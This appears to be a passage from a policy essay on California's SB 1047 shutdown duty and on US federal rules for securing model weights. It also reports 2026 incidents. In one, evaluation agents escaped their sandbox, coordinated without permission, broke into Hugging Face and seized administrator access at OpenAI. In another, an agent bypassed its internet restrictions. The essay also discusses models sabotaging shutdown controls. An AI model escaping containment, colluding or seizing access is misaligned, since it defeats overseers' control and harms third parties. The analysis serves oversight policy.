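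OpenAI did not face this choice in July, because the model mainly responsible had no outside users. A test version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards played a smaller part. The company also sold GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, but it could stop the tests and leave the commercial version running. A full shutdown of GPT-5.6 Sol in the bill's sense would have cut off every customer, so the ability to stop one use of a model may often be more useful than the ability to stop all of them.

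### The kill-switch dispute

Representative Lofgren had objected to the shutdown duty, which critics called a "kill switch", because of its effect on open-weight models. If a developer had to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded, it could not lawfully publish a covered model's weights, because anyone can run a downloaded copy offline, where the developer cannot shut it down.

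Wiener replied in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that she had misread the bill. He wrote that developers had to be able to shut down a model only while it was in their possession, and that their responsibility ended once they released the weights. The Assembly committee had similarly assured open-source developers in June that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch".

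Wiener was right about the substance. Lofgren's reading had a little more support in the June version. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it, that version applied the words "controlled by a developer" to derivatives of a covered model but not to the model itself. But unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so the limit probably applied to downloaded copies even then. Wiener's word "possession" was, however, narrower than the bill's "controlled", since a developer may well control a copy that is on a cloud partner's machines and so in the partner's possession.

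His answer settles the complaint about open-weight models but somewhat weakens the security case. If a published model turned out to be good at attacking power grids, the shutdown duty would have offered no way to recall it. The bill's only protection in that case was its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

### The July intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models worked as agents: each copy used computer tools to pursue its task without step-by-step direction. Some escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,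 reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack.

The investigators did not examine how OpenAI detected the attack or responded to it, so the following dates come mainly from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **27 June** | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call responders advise that they need not stop it |
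| **5 July** | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| **7 July** | Hacking evaluations resume |
| **8 July** | Agents reach the internet |
| **11–13 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| **19 July** | An alert reveals new activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
| **20 July** | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack and begins containment |
| **23 July** | Staff report that all work with the main model's family has stopped, and lock down the weights |
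| **25 July** | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| **29 July** | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more saved version from the same family |

Eight days after the break-in began, OpenAI received the alert that led to its response. It took its first containment measures within about a day, but by then the attack was over. Wijk and colleagues found that activity dropped after many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and they do not know why those runs ended. A faster shutdown on 20 July would not have reduced the harm to Hugging Face. It might have limited the damage at OpenAI, where agents had gained administrator rights over part of the research environment on 19 July.

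The more revealing decision came on 27 June, when responders who had an alert and knew which evaluation had caused it judged that they didn't have to stop it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were unable to. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

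Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI intervened on 5 July, made repairs over two days and resumed its tests. A day later, the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown weakness. A pause helps only if the developer uses it to find out what went wrong, and in June and early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were working together.

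SB 1047 could have helped with the June decision because it required a developer's safety protocol to describe the conditions for a full shutdown. A company might have written a similar rule for single tests, such as stopping any evaluation in which a model tampers with a system outside its task, which would have left the on-call staff with less to decide. But a company thinking only of mass casualties could have set a shutdown condition that the June activity was far from meeting.

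The delays late in the July response are better evidence for the duty itself. OpenAI took three days from the start of containment to report that it had shut down the model family, and another six to find a version it had missed. It may have spent some of the three days shutting models down in stages by choice, but missing a version was a record-keeping failure. That version saw little use, so the oversight may have done no harm. Still, a developer cannot promptly shut down every copy of a model unless it knows where they all are, and an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI knew this before an emergency.

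Even a complete shutdown of the main model would have left responders with more to do. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Responders therefore also had to remove accounts and rebuild machines, but the bill's definition of a full shutdown mentions neither step.

### The September training run

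OpenAI tightened its procedures after the July attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), new monitoring tools were supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the training run or evaluation at once.

On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* says that the failure left staff confused about whether to stop the run, and that someone stopped it manually about two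 and a half hours after the acknowledgement. Under the August rule, staff should have paused it within half an hour of the alert, about two hours sooner than they did.

This time the incident was detected quickly, but the shutdown was slow. OpenAI had a basic shutdown capability, since the manual shutdown worked once somebody used it. It lacked a working automatic mechanism and clear instructions for what to do when that mechanism failed. The delay appears to have done little harm, because the agent was only looking for the answer to a search task. Two extra hours would have mattered far more in July, when agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

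A faster response is possible, at least on a smaller scale. On 28 July UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers while testing an OpenAI model, which had used outside accounts and services without permission. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

The incidents support a shutdown requirement that includes drills and written conditions for when to act more than one that only requires an off switch, which OpenAI had throughout. SB 1047 required written conditions and a yearly audit, but it did not mention drills and set no time limit beyond "promptly". An auditor who had tested the automatic stop might have found the fault before September.

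The bill would not have enabled the state to intervene in time. It gave a developer 72 hours to report an incident to the Attorney General, who would then have had to persuade a court to order a shutdown. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a similar incident could have ended before the Attorney General received a report.

Wiener has since proposed intervening earlier. In the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, he and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to agree, with outside verification, to pace development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. Such a pact would reduce the number of models that developers may later have to shut down quickly.

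### The shutdown system as a target

The ability to shut down a widely used model could itself threaten national security. An enemy about to attack hospitals or power companies would gain from first switching off the models that help defend them. It might manage this without breaking into the shutdown system, by using a stolen account to stage something alarming and waiting for the developer to react. A stricter rule for stopping the model would make this easier. OpenAI's August rule limits the danger because it applies to training runs and evaluations, where a false alarm wastes research time but does not cut off a hospital.

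The duty would have added less to this risk than it seems. Every developer already needs some way to cancel jobs and withdraw a faulty model, and an intruder with administrator rights could abuse those controls whether or not a law required them. The extra danger comes from having a single command that stops everything, and SB 1047 did not require one. A developer could have kept separate controls for each service and required two people to approve the largest shutdowns, though this would have added a few minutes' delay.

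An attacker might also want to prevent a shutdown. OpenAI's report advises companies to assume that models may attack the systems that control them, and to add safeguards against this. Engineers use administrator rights like those that agents gained on 19 July to stop and restart work. If a developer relies on the same system for an emergency shutdown, the model could already control it. The shutdown controls therefore need to be on machines that the model cannot reach.

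The risk of sabotage justifies guarding and dividing the shutdown controls, but not doing without them. A developer can usually restore a model within hours of a false shutdown, but it cannot take back data that an uncontrolled model has already copied from someone else's network. SB 1047's security clause protected the model itself but did not mention the shutdown system, which suggests that sabotage of the controls received little thought.

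## What has federal law required of developers who hold powerful weights?

As SB 1047's supporters said, no federal law in August 2024 required a private developer to protect its weights from theft simply because it held a frontier model. The nearest federal measure required developers to tell the Commerce Department how they protected their weights, but did not require that protection to be strong. This reporting requirement ended in January 2025. By December 2026, the closest Congress had come to a security requirement for weights was a law about companies that supply AI to the Pentagon.

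The measures that touched weights in August 2024 did quite different things:

| Measure | What it did | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14110 (2023)** | Required reports on who held weights and how they protected them | Developers of the largest models |
| **White House commitments (2023)** | Recorded promises to protect unreleased weights | Nobody in law |
| **NIST and NSA documents (2024)** | Gave advice on protecting weights | Nobody |
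| **Economic Espionage Act and computer-crime law** | Made stealing weights a crime | The thief |
| **Contract and clearance rules** | Required protection for government information | Companies doing government work |

### Reports to the Commerce Department

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that SB 1047 also used. Companies had to report who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them.

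The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from it. Commerce began requiring reports in January 2024. Anyone who wilfully refused risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Developers were required only to answer, so one that kept its weights in an ordinary cloud account behind a shared password would have complied by reporting that.

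The duty was therefore weaker than the one in SB 53, which makes a developer follow the practices it describes. It could still have helped, because officials who learned that a company had left its weights exposed could have warned it, and having to describe its defences to the government gives a company a reason to find out what they are. But the order gave Commerce no power to compel a company that ignored the warning, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General go to court.

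In September 2024, while Governor Newsom was considering SB 1047, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule, which it never finalized, to make the reports regular. Developers would have notified BIS each quarter about large training runs under way or planned for the next six months. They would then have answered written questions, including some about the possession and protection of weights. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The proposal set no minimum level of security and relied on quarterly notices instead of prompt incident reports, so the government might not have heard of a theft for months.

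President Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office (Mondaq, 2026). Companies had been reporting under it for about a year.

### Promises and advice

In July 2023, before issuing the order, the White House obtained promises about weight security from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who needed it for their jobs, run a programme to detect insider threats and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. These promises went further than the order's reporting duty because they concerned the protections themselves, and they included some of the steps that RAND urged frontier companies to take a year later. They covered only models more powerful than those on the market in mid-2023, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially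 the same subjects came into force.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that publicly claimed to secure its weights but did not might face a case. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. That could be hard, because few people choose a chatbot for the security of its weights. A developer that made no claims about security would not risk a deception case.

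The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices without any broken promise. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed, in a case against the hotel group Wyndham, that careless cybersecurity can count as one. This is the best candidate for a federal security duty that SB 1047's supporters overlooked. But the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid. The FTC's security cases have mostly concerned customers' personal data, where the injury is fairly direct. If a thief used stolen weights to attack a hospital, the FTC would have to persuade a court that the developer's weak security had injured consumers, even though a criminal chose to carry out the attack. A lawyer could argue this, but in August 2024 no developer had reason to treat it as settled law.

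Federal agencies had also published good advice. In April 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners recommended isolating stored weights in a highly restricted part of the network. In July a draft from NIST asked developers to assess and manage the risk of theft. A company could ignore both documents without penalty. SB 1047 would have given the NIST guidance some legal force, because a developer that ignored it would have had to explain to a California court how it had "considered" the guidance. On this point state law would have directly supported federal policy by adding a consequence for disregarding federal experts' advice.

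### Laws aimed at the thief

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing trade secrets a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, with both offenses. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into the developer's computers. Together, the two laws almost certainly forbid every way of stealing a closed model's weights. They may well deter an employee in San Francisco, but an intelligence officer in Beijing faces little risk of punishment under either.

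The Economic Espionage Act also contains something like a security duty, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. SB 1047 also used the word "reasonable", but it would have allowed the state to sue a careless developer. Under the federal Act, the developer's carelessness instead helps the thief, who can argue that the weights were never a trade secret.

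Developers have an incentive to meet this condition because they want the law's protection, but that incentive again reflects only their own potential losses. The condition is also easy to satisfy, since courts have often accepted ordinary business precautions, such as passwords, locked rooms and confidentiality agreements, that would barely delay a foreign intelligence service.

### Government contractors and listed companies

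Some companies had federal security duties in 2024 because of the work they did. Defence contractors that handled sensitive but unclassified information had to follow a long list of NIST controls, and companies with access to classified information had to follow stricter rules on buildings, computers and staff. These duties protect the government's information, and a developer's commercial weights do not become government information just because an agency pays to use the model. If the developer installed a copy on a classified network, the rules would protect that copy but not identical copies on its commercial servers.

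Securities law imposes another duty to report. Listed companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important. A listed company might therefore have had to announce a theft of weights, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed in 2024.

Before 2025, export controls did not require developers to secure model weights either. They had no entry for weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the regulations' definition of "technology" includes the word "models", but that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before today's AI. Even if a court had read the word to cover weights, the rules would have restricted where a developer could send them, not how it had to store them.

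### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department created an export control for model weights in the last week of the Biden administration. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework*, dated 13 January 2025, presented controls on advanced chips and "certain closed artificial intelligence (AI) model weights". The rule, which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added item 4E091 to the list of controlled goods and technology. This item covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt (Akin Gump, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*).

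According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, to re-export them from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them within a foreign country. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes an exception for companies based in a list of approved countries, provided that any ultimate parent was based in one too. The rule also gave cloud companies a new warning sign, which was a request for help training a model covered by the control from a customer with headquarters or a parent in certain countries.

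The rule did contain some security requirements, which according to Akin Gump applied where companies stored advanced models or built large clusters of chips in riskier destinations outside the United States. A developer might have had to protect a copy in one of these places to a federal standard, but could have protected an identical copy in Virginia however it liked. The two copies would be equally valuable to a thief, and the rule would have made the American one the easier target.

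The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but developers had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it. The text remained in the federal regulations for another 18 months, leaving companies to make what the law firm Pillsbury called "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

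BIS announced the formal rescission in mid-November 2026, as part of a wider rule described in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) expected it to take effect on publication on 19 November. The replacement requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre gives companies from China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. That could hamper a Chinese company trying to sell access to a stolen model, but it does nothing to prevent the theft.

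### An export licence and a duty to prevent theft

Export controls govern what the owner of the weights chooses to do with them, and require the owner to ask permission before sending the file abroad. A theft involves no choice by the owner. A developer could keep its weights on a badly guarded server in California, send nothing abroad and show the files to no foreigner, and it would comply fully with the export rules until a foreign agency copied the file. The agency would then have exported the weights without a licence, but the licence requirement would not have stopped it.

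Export controls encourage some security, mainly through the "deemed export" rule. When a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats that as an export to the person's home country. A developer with foreign engineers would therefore have to track and restrict who could open the weight files. These access controls also protect against dishonest employees. The company has a reason to take the controls seriously because it can face civil penalties for an unlicensed export even if it made an honest mistake.

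But export controls sort people by nationality, while a security programme has to consider what anyone with access might do. An American engineer being blackmailed by a foreign intelligence service needs no licence to open the files. Export controls also do not directly require a developer to patch its software, look for forgotten backups or check its suppliers, all of which help prevent theft.

The government probably could not treat an ordinary theft of weights as an unlicensed export by the victim, because the company would not have sent or shown the weights to anyone. If the company had left them on a public server with no password, prosecutors might argue that it had knowingly made them available to foreigners. Even if the government could treat thefts as exports, developers would learn that their security was inadequate only after a theft.

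The government can use export licences to protect weights by attaching security conditions to them, as BIS did for some storage abroad. Those conditions apply only to companies that apply for a licence, and only to the copies they export.

Export controls on weights can do little more once a thief has the file. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that after a model's weights are published, export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Much the same applies to stolen weights. The obvious chokepoint is chips, but a thief needs few of them to run one copy.

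### Licences for two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls against an AI developer much more forcefully than the Diffusion Rule would have. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Six days later, Rep. Liccardo's office wrote to Lutnick that this appeared to be "a significant new application of export control authorities" (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to Mayer Brown, the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

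The concern was misuse by customers. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that gave users the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised the problem and that the administration believed Anthropic had not responded seriously.

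Lutnick relaxed the requirement on 26 June. His second letter, which Axios saw, let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, ending a licence requirement that had lasted 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes his explanation that BIS had reassessed the risk of diversion, and the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced Anthropic's confirmation from the same day.

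The licence requirement rested on doubtful legal ground. Lutnick relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about diversion to foreign military intelligence. As Mayer Brown points out, that rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, and nobody had used it before to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Commerce also had to treat a customer's use of the model over the internet as an export, although BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to software without transferring it was not an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises the question of whether a company that answers a foreigner's prompt has "exported" anything.

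A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the first letter set aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and were not legally required to.

The episode changed little about weight security. Anthropic withdrew its models from customers, but the letter's only effect on storage was, at most, to limit which employees could see the weights. A spy who had copied them on 11 June could still have run the models on 13 June, when Anthropic's paying customers could not. Commerce imposed no rule against leaving the weights badly guarded. If foreign access to the models' hacking abilities was dangerous enough to justify withdrawing the models worldwide, it was surely dangerous enough to justify such a rule.

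### The 2025 plan and the order of June 2026

The administration had already acknowledged the risk of theft. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies, together with CAISI, work with leading American developers to protect their innovations from hackers and insiders. It also called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence work. Both recommendations gave tasks to federal agencies. The agencies' help matters at RAND's highest security levels, but a developer could decline it and store its weights however it chose.

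Trump issued the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, ten days before the first letter to Anthropic. Its opening section commits the government to protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but the sections that follow do not require developers to prevent such theft. They direct agencies to strengthen federal computer systems, set up a clearinghouse for software flaws under the Treasury, and develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

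The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to Mondaq, the administration had earlier considered a 90-day period. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

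This part of the order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk, but as a way to keep a developer's secrets from leaking once the government has access to its models. Mondaq notes that agencies still had to work out the safeguards for weights, and advises developers to check them before taking part. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't concern any duty the developer has to protect its weights for the public's sake.

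Section 4 makes it a priority for the Attorney General to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. This could cover a hacker who used one model to steal another. It adds no new crime, and as in 2024, federal law penalizes the thief but not the developer that made the theft easy. The December 2025 order against state AI laws did not create a federal security duty either.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

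The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August 2026 but did not publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal website Lawfare, which models the framework covered and who could read it. He calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in the title.

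Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (August 2026) that after the letter to Anthropic no developer could safely refuse a government request. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly introduced the change as "bad news". OpenAI released the model broadly only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light on 8 July.

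This is good evidence that the government could delay a release without a formal licence. It is weaker evidence of a settled system, because it covers only two companies over a few weeks, and OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step. Conner is a firm critic of the administration, but the lawyers writing for Mondaq, who had no obvious reason to attack the order, also expected that participation might become nearly mandatory in practice.

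Even a real licence to release a model would differ from a duty to guard it. The government would decide who may use the model and when, but the risk of theft begins during training, months before anyone asks for permission, and continues after release. A licensing system could still protect weights if officials made good security a condition of approval. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI — but they're classified* (2026), a conservative outlet's second-hand summary of reporting by Axios, hints at such a condition. It describes a framework that covers only closed models and has them hosted in secure environments during the review. That appears to apply only to the weeks of the review, not to the developer's ordinary storage.

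If the classified text contains a condition on weight security, it might change what developers do, but it would be a poor substitute for a published duty. A company would not know what the condition required until it joined, outside experts could not judge whether it was strict enough, and a company that thought it unreasonable would have trouble challenging it in court. The law firm Paul, Weiss warned in June that the benchmarks for covered models might never become public.

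The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is public but has no legal force. President Trump signed it with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Good internal controls would include protection for weights, and an auditor could test that protection. But like the 2023 promises, the accord gives no official the power to order a company to improve its security. At most, a company that misled the public about its compliance might face a deception case.

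### Security terms for Pentagon suppliers

Congress has gone further for AI that the military buys. The annual defence policy act, enacted in December 2025, contains numerous provisions on cybersecurity and AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). One of them, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires. The protected material includes source code, training data and "numerical parameters (including model weights)".

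The framework must include requirements for contractors and concentrate on the most capable systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to want. Security must be proportional to the risk to national security or foreign policy if someone steals a system or tampers with it. For the highest-risk systems, contractors must provide protection similar to that of "national security systems", the computers the government uses for purposes such as intelligence and military command. This goal is close to RAND's level 5. The secretary must also weigh the benefits of these requirements against how much they would slow AI development.

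Section 1513 is therefore a plan for a real duty to secure weights, with protection tied to the harm a theft could do. It does not bind contractors directly. The Pentagon must first write the framework and then add it to its contract rules, including, according to Mondaq, the certification programme for defence contractors' cybersecurity. The act required a progress report to Congress within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026, but set no deadline for the framework.

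The duty's reach also depends on how the Pentagon interprets it. The act covers the weights of any system that the department acquires. If the department buys a model that the developer also sells to the public, every copy has the same weights, so guarding only the military's copy would achieve little. On that reasoning, one Pentagon contract could oblige a developer to protect every copy of the model. But the act also requires the secretary to tailor the requirements narrowly to what each contractor develops, stores or hosts, and a developer would argue that its commercial servers are outside the contract.

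Civilian agencies have been less ambitious. In September 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, issued a contract clause for language models. According to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the clause applies when an agency puts government data into a model or gets such data out of it, and its title refers to safeguarding that data. Protecting the data better may also make the weights safer, but a developer could comply with such a clause and still have its weights stolen.

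Any duty that comes with a contract also depends on the developer wanting the contract and being able to get it. According to the Center for American Progress, the Pentagon has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February 2026 and has sought to designate the company a "supply chain risk". If that dispute keeps Anthropic out of defence contracts, section 1513 will not apply to the company, even though Commerce considered its models too dangerous for any foreigner to use.

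## Why did no federal rule require developers to protect their weights?

Up to August 2024, no federal rule required private developers to protect their weights, mainly because no agency had clear power to impose one and no publicly known theft had given Congress a pressing reason to create that power. This explanation is partly inference. Hardly anyone had proposed such a rule to federal officials, so they seldom gave reasons for rejecting one, and the reasons they did record are mostly about AI regulation in general.

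The reasons for the lack of a federal rule matter to the argument for a state duty. If Congress had just not addressed the subject yet, California was filling a gap, but if federal officials had considered such duties and judged them harmful, California was overriding their judgement while claiming to help them.

### Old powers and a new industry

An American agency can impose a duty only if a statute authorizes it, and in 2024 no statute gave any agency general power over the security of AI developers. CISA can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies but mostly just advises private companies. NIST writes standards that it cannot enforce. The Biden administration therefore relied on the Defense Production Act's power to collect information. The Act's other main powers, which let the government put its own orders first and pay companies to expand production, do not suit a requirement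 to protect weights that the government is not buying.

The Supreme Court had also made it riskier for agencies to rely on broad readings of old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it settles a question of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided two months before the California Assembly passed SB 1047, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. It is a fairly safe inference that these rulings discouraged officials from attempting a security rule for AI.

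The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had recently tried and failed to extend existing rules to cybersecurity. States inspect public water systems under federal rules, and in March 2023 the EPA issued a memorandum telling them to check cybersecurity during those inspections. The rules did not mention cybersecurity, but the EPA argued that a plant's computers were now part of the equipment that inspectors already had to examine. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, two associations of water suppliers joined them, and in July a federal appeals court suspended the memorandum. The EPA withdrew it in October, before the court had decided whether the agency had the power it claimed. About six weeks later, hackers whom American officials linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, probably by using its default password.

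The EPA had an existing inspection to build on, but no agency inspected AI developers, because the United States regulates cybersecurity one sector at a time. Banks, hospitals, power grids and nuclear plants each have their own rules and regulator, and a company outside these sectors may have no security regulator. In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the White House said that the lack of mandatory requirements had produced inadequate and inconsistent results. It planned to use existing powers sector by sector and ask Congress for any that were missing.

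Congress favored the same practice. In December 2024 a House task force on AI recommended regulating AI through the existing sectors and in small steps. The task force had 24 members from both parties and was led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as chairman and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its approach works well for AI that reads X-rays, because the medical device regulator already knows the subject. But it leaves out frontier developers' own servers, which belong to no regulated sector.

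The government did have some authority, however. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used export law to set security conditions for some weights stored abroad, and in June 2026 it used export law to make Anthropic seek a licence for two models. An administration determined to protect weights might have tried something similar domestically, though export law would have been a poor basis for it. Officials can also get developers to cooperate without a statute. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the government's early reviews of new models relied on pressure and had no legal basis, and that developers probably complied because resisting would have been worse for them.

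Federal agencies lacked the power to require protection of weights, and federal regulation is usually organized by sector. Both explanations support the case for SB 1047, because neither implies that guarding weights is unnecessary or harmful. A state legislature can create a new duty for a new industry without finding authority for it in a law from 1950. But these explanations cover only why the agencies did not act. Congress could have given them the power at any time.

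### What Congress considered in 2023 and 2024

Members of Congress considered the theft of models. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for an independent body that would license developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models. They also called for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models from China and other rivals, measures that address deliberate transfers more than theft.

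Four senators came much closer to such a rule in April 2024, two months after Wiener introduced SB 1047. Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, released a framework to address extreme risks from AI, namely biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or built for dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Their developers would have had to notify a federal overseer before training and meet cybersecurity standards meant to prevent leaks or theft of the models. The senators left open whether the overseer would be a new agency, a body drawn from several agencies, or part of the Commerce or Energy Department.

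This proposal was the federal version of the duty in SB 1047, and it had support from both parties. But it was only an outline, so it placed no legal obligation on companies.

In May 2024 a separate Senate group led by Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, published a roadmap for AI legislation. It asked committees to work out when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons data. Classification would have brought very strict storage rules, but the roadmap only proposed studying it. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act, a bill to give the Commerce Department clearer power over exports of AI systems. The full House never voted on the bill, which would have restricted where developers sent their weights rather than how they stored them.

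Romney's group, joined by Senator Maggie Hassan, introduced its framework as a bill on 19 December 2024. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, required frontier developers to meet cybersecurity standards and made them submit models for review before release. The bill was still in committee when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and Romney retired.

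| Proposal | Bearing on the theft of weights | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| **Blumenthal–Hawley outline, September 2023** | Licences for developers; limits on transfers to rivals | Outline |
| **Romney group's framework, April 2024** | Cybersecurity standards against leaks and theft | Outline |
| **Senate roadmap, May 2024** | Study of when to classify an AI system | Report to committees |
| **ENFORCE Act, May 2024** | Clearer power over exports | Passed in committee |
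| **Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024** | Cybersecurity standards for frontier developers | Died in committee |

Both plans by Romney's group combined weight security with federal review of models before release, which was far more controversial. A member of Congress who wanted developers to secure their weights but disliked licensing could not vote for the security standards separately. This may have hurt the standards' chances, although the December 2024 bill had so little time to pass that it would probably have failed in any form.

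Congress's procedures are a better-documented obstacle. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft on AI over which up to eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split it into 11 bills to suit the committees, and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports a similar dispute in the Senate that November over whether a single new committee should take charge of AI. Senator John Hickenlooper, who proposed the committee, said of the three years since Schumer's group began work: "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

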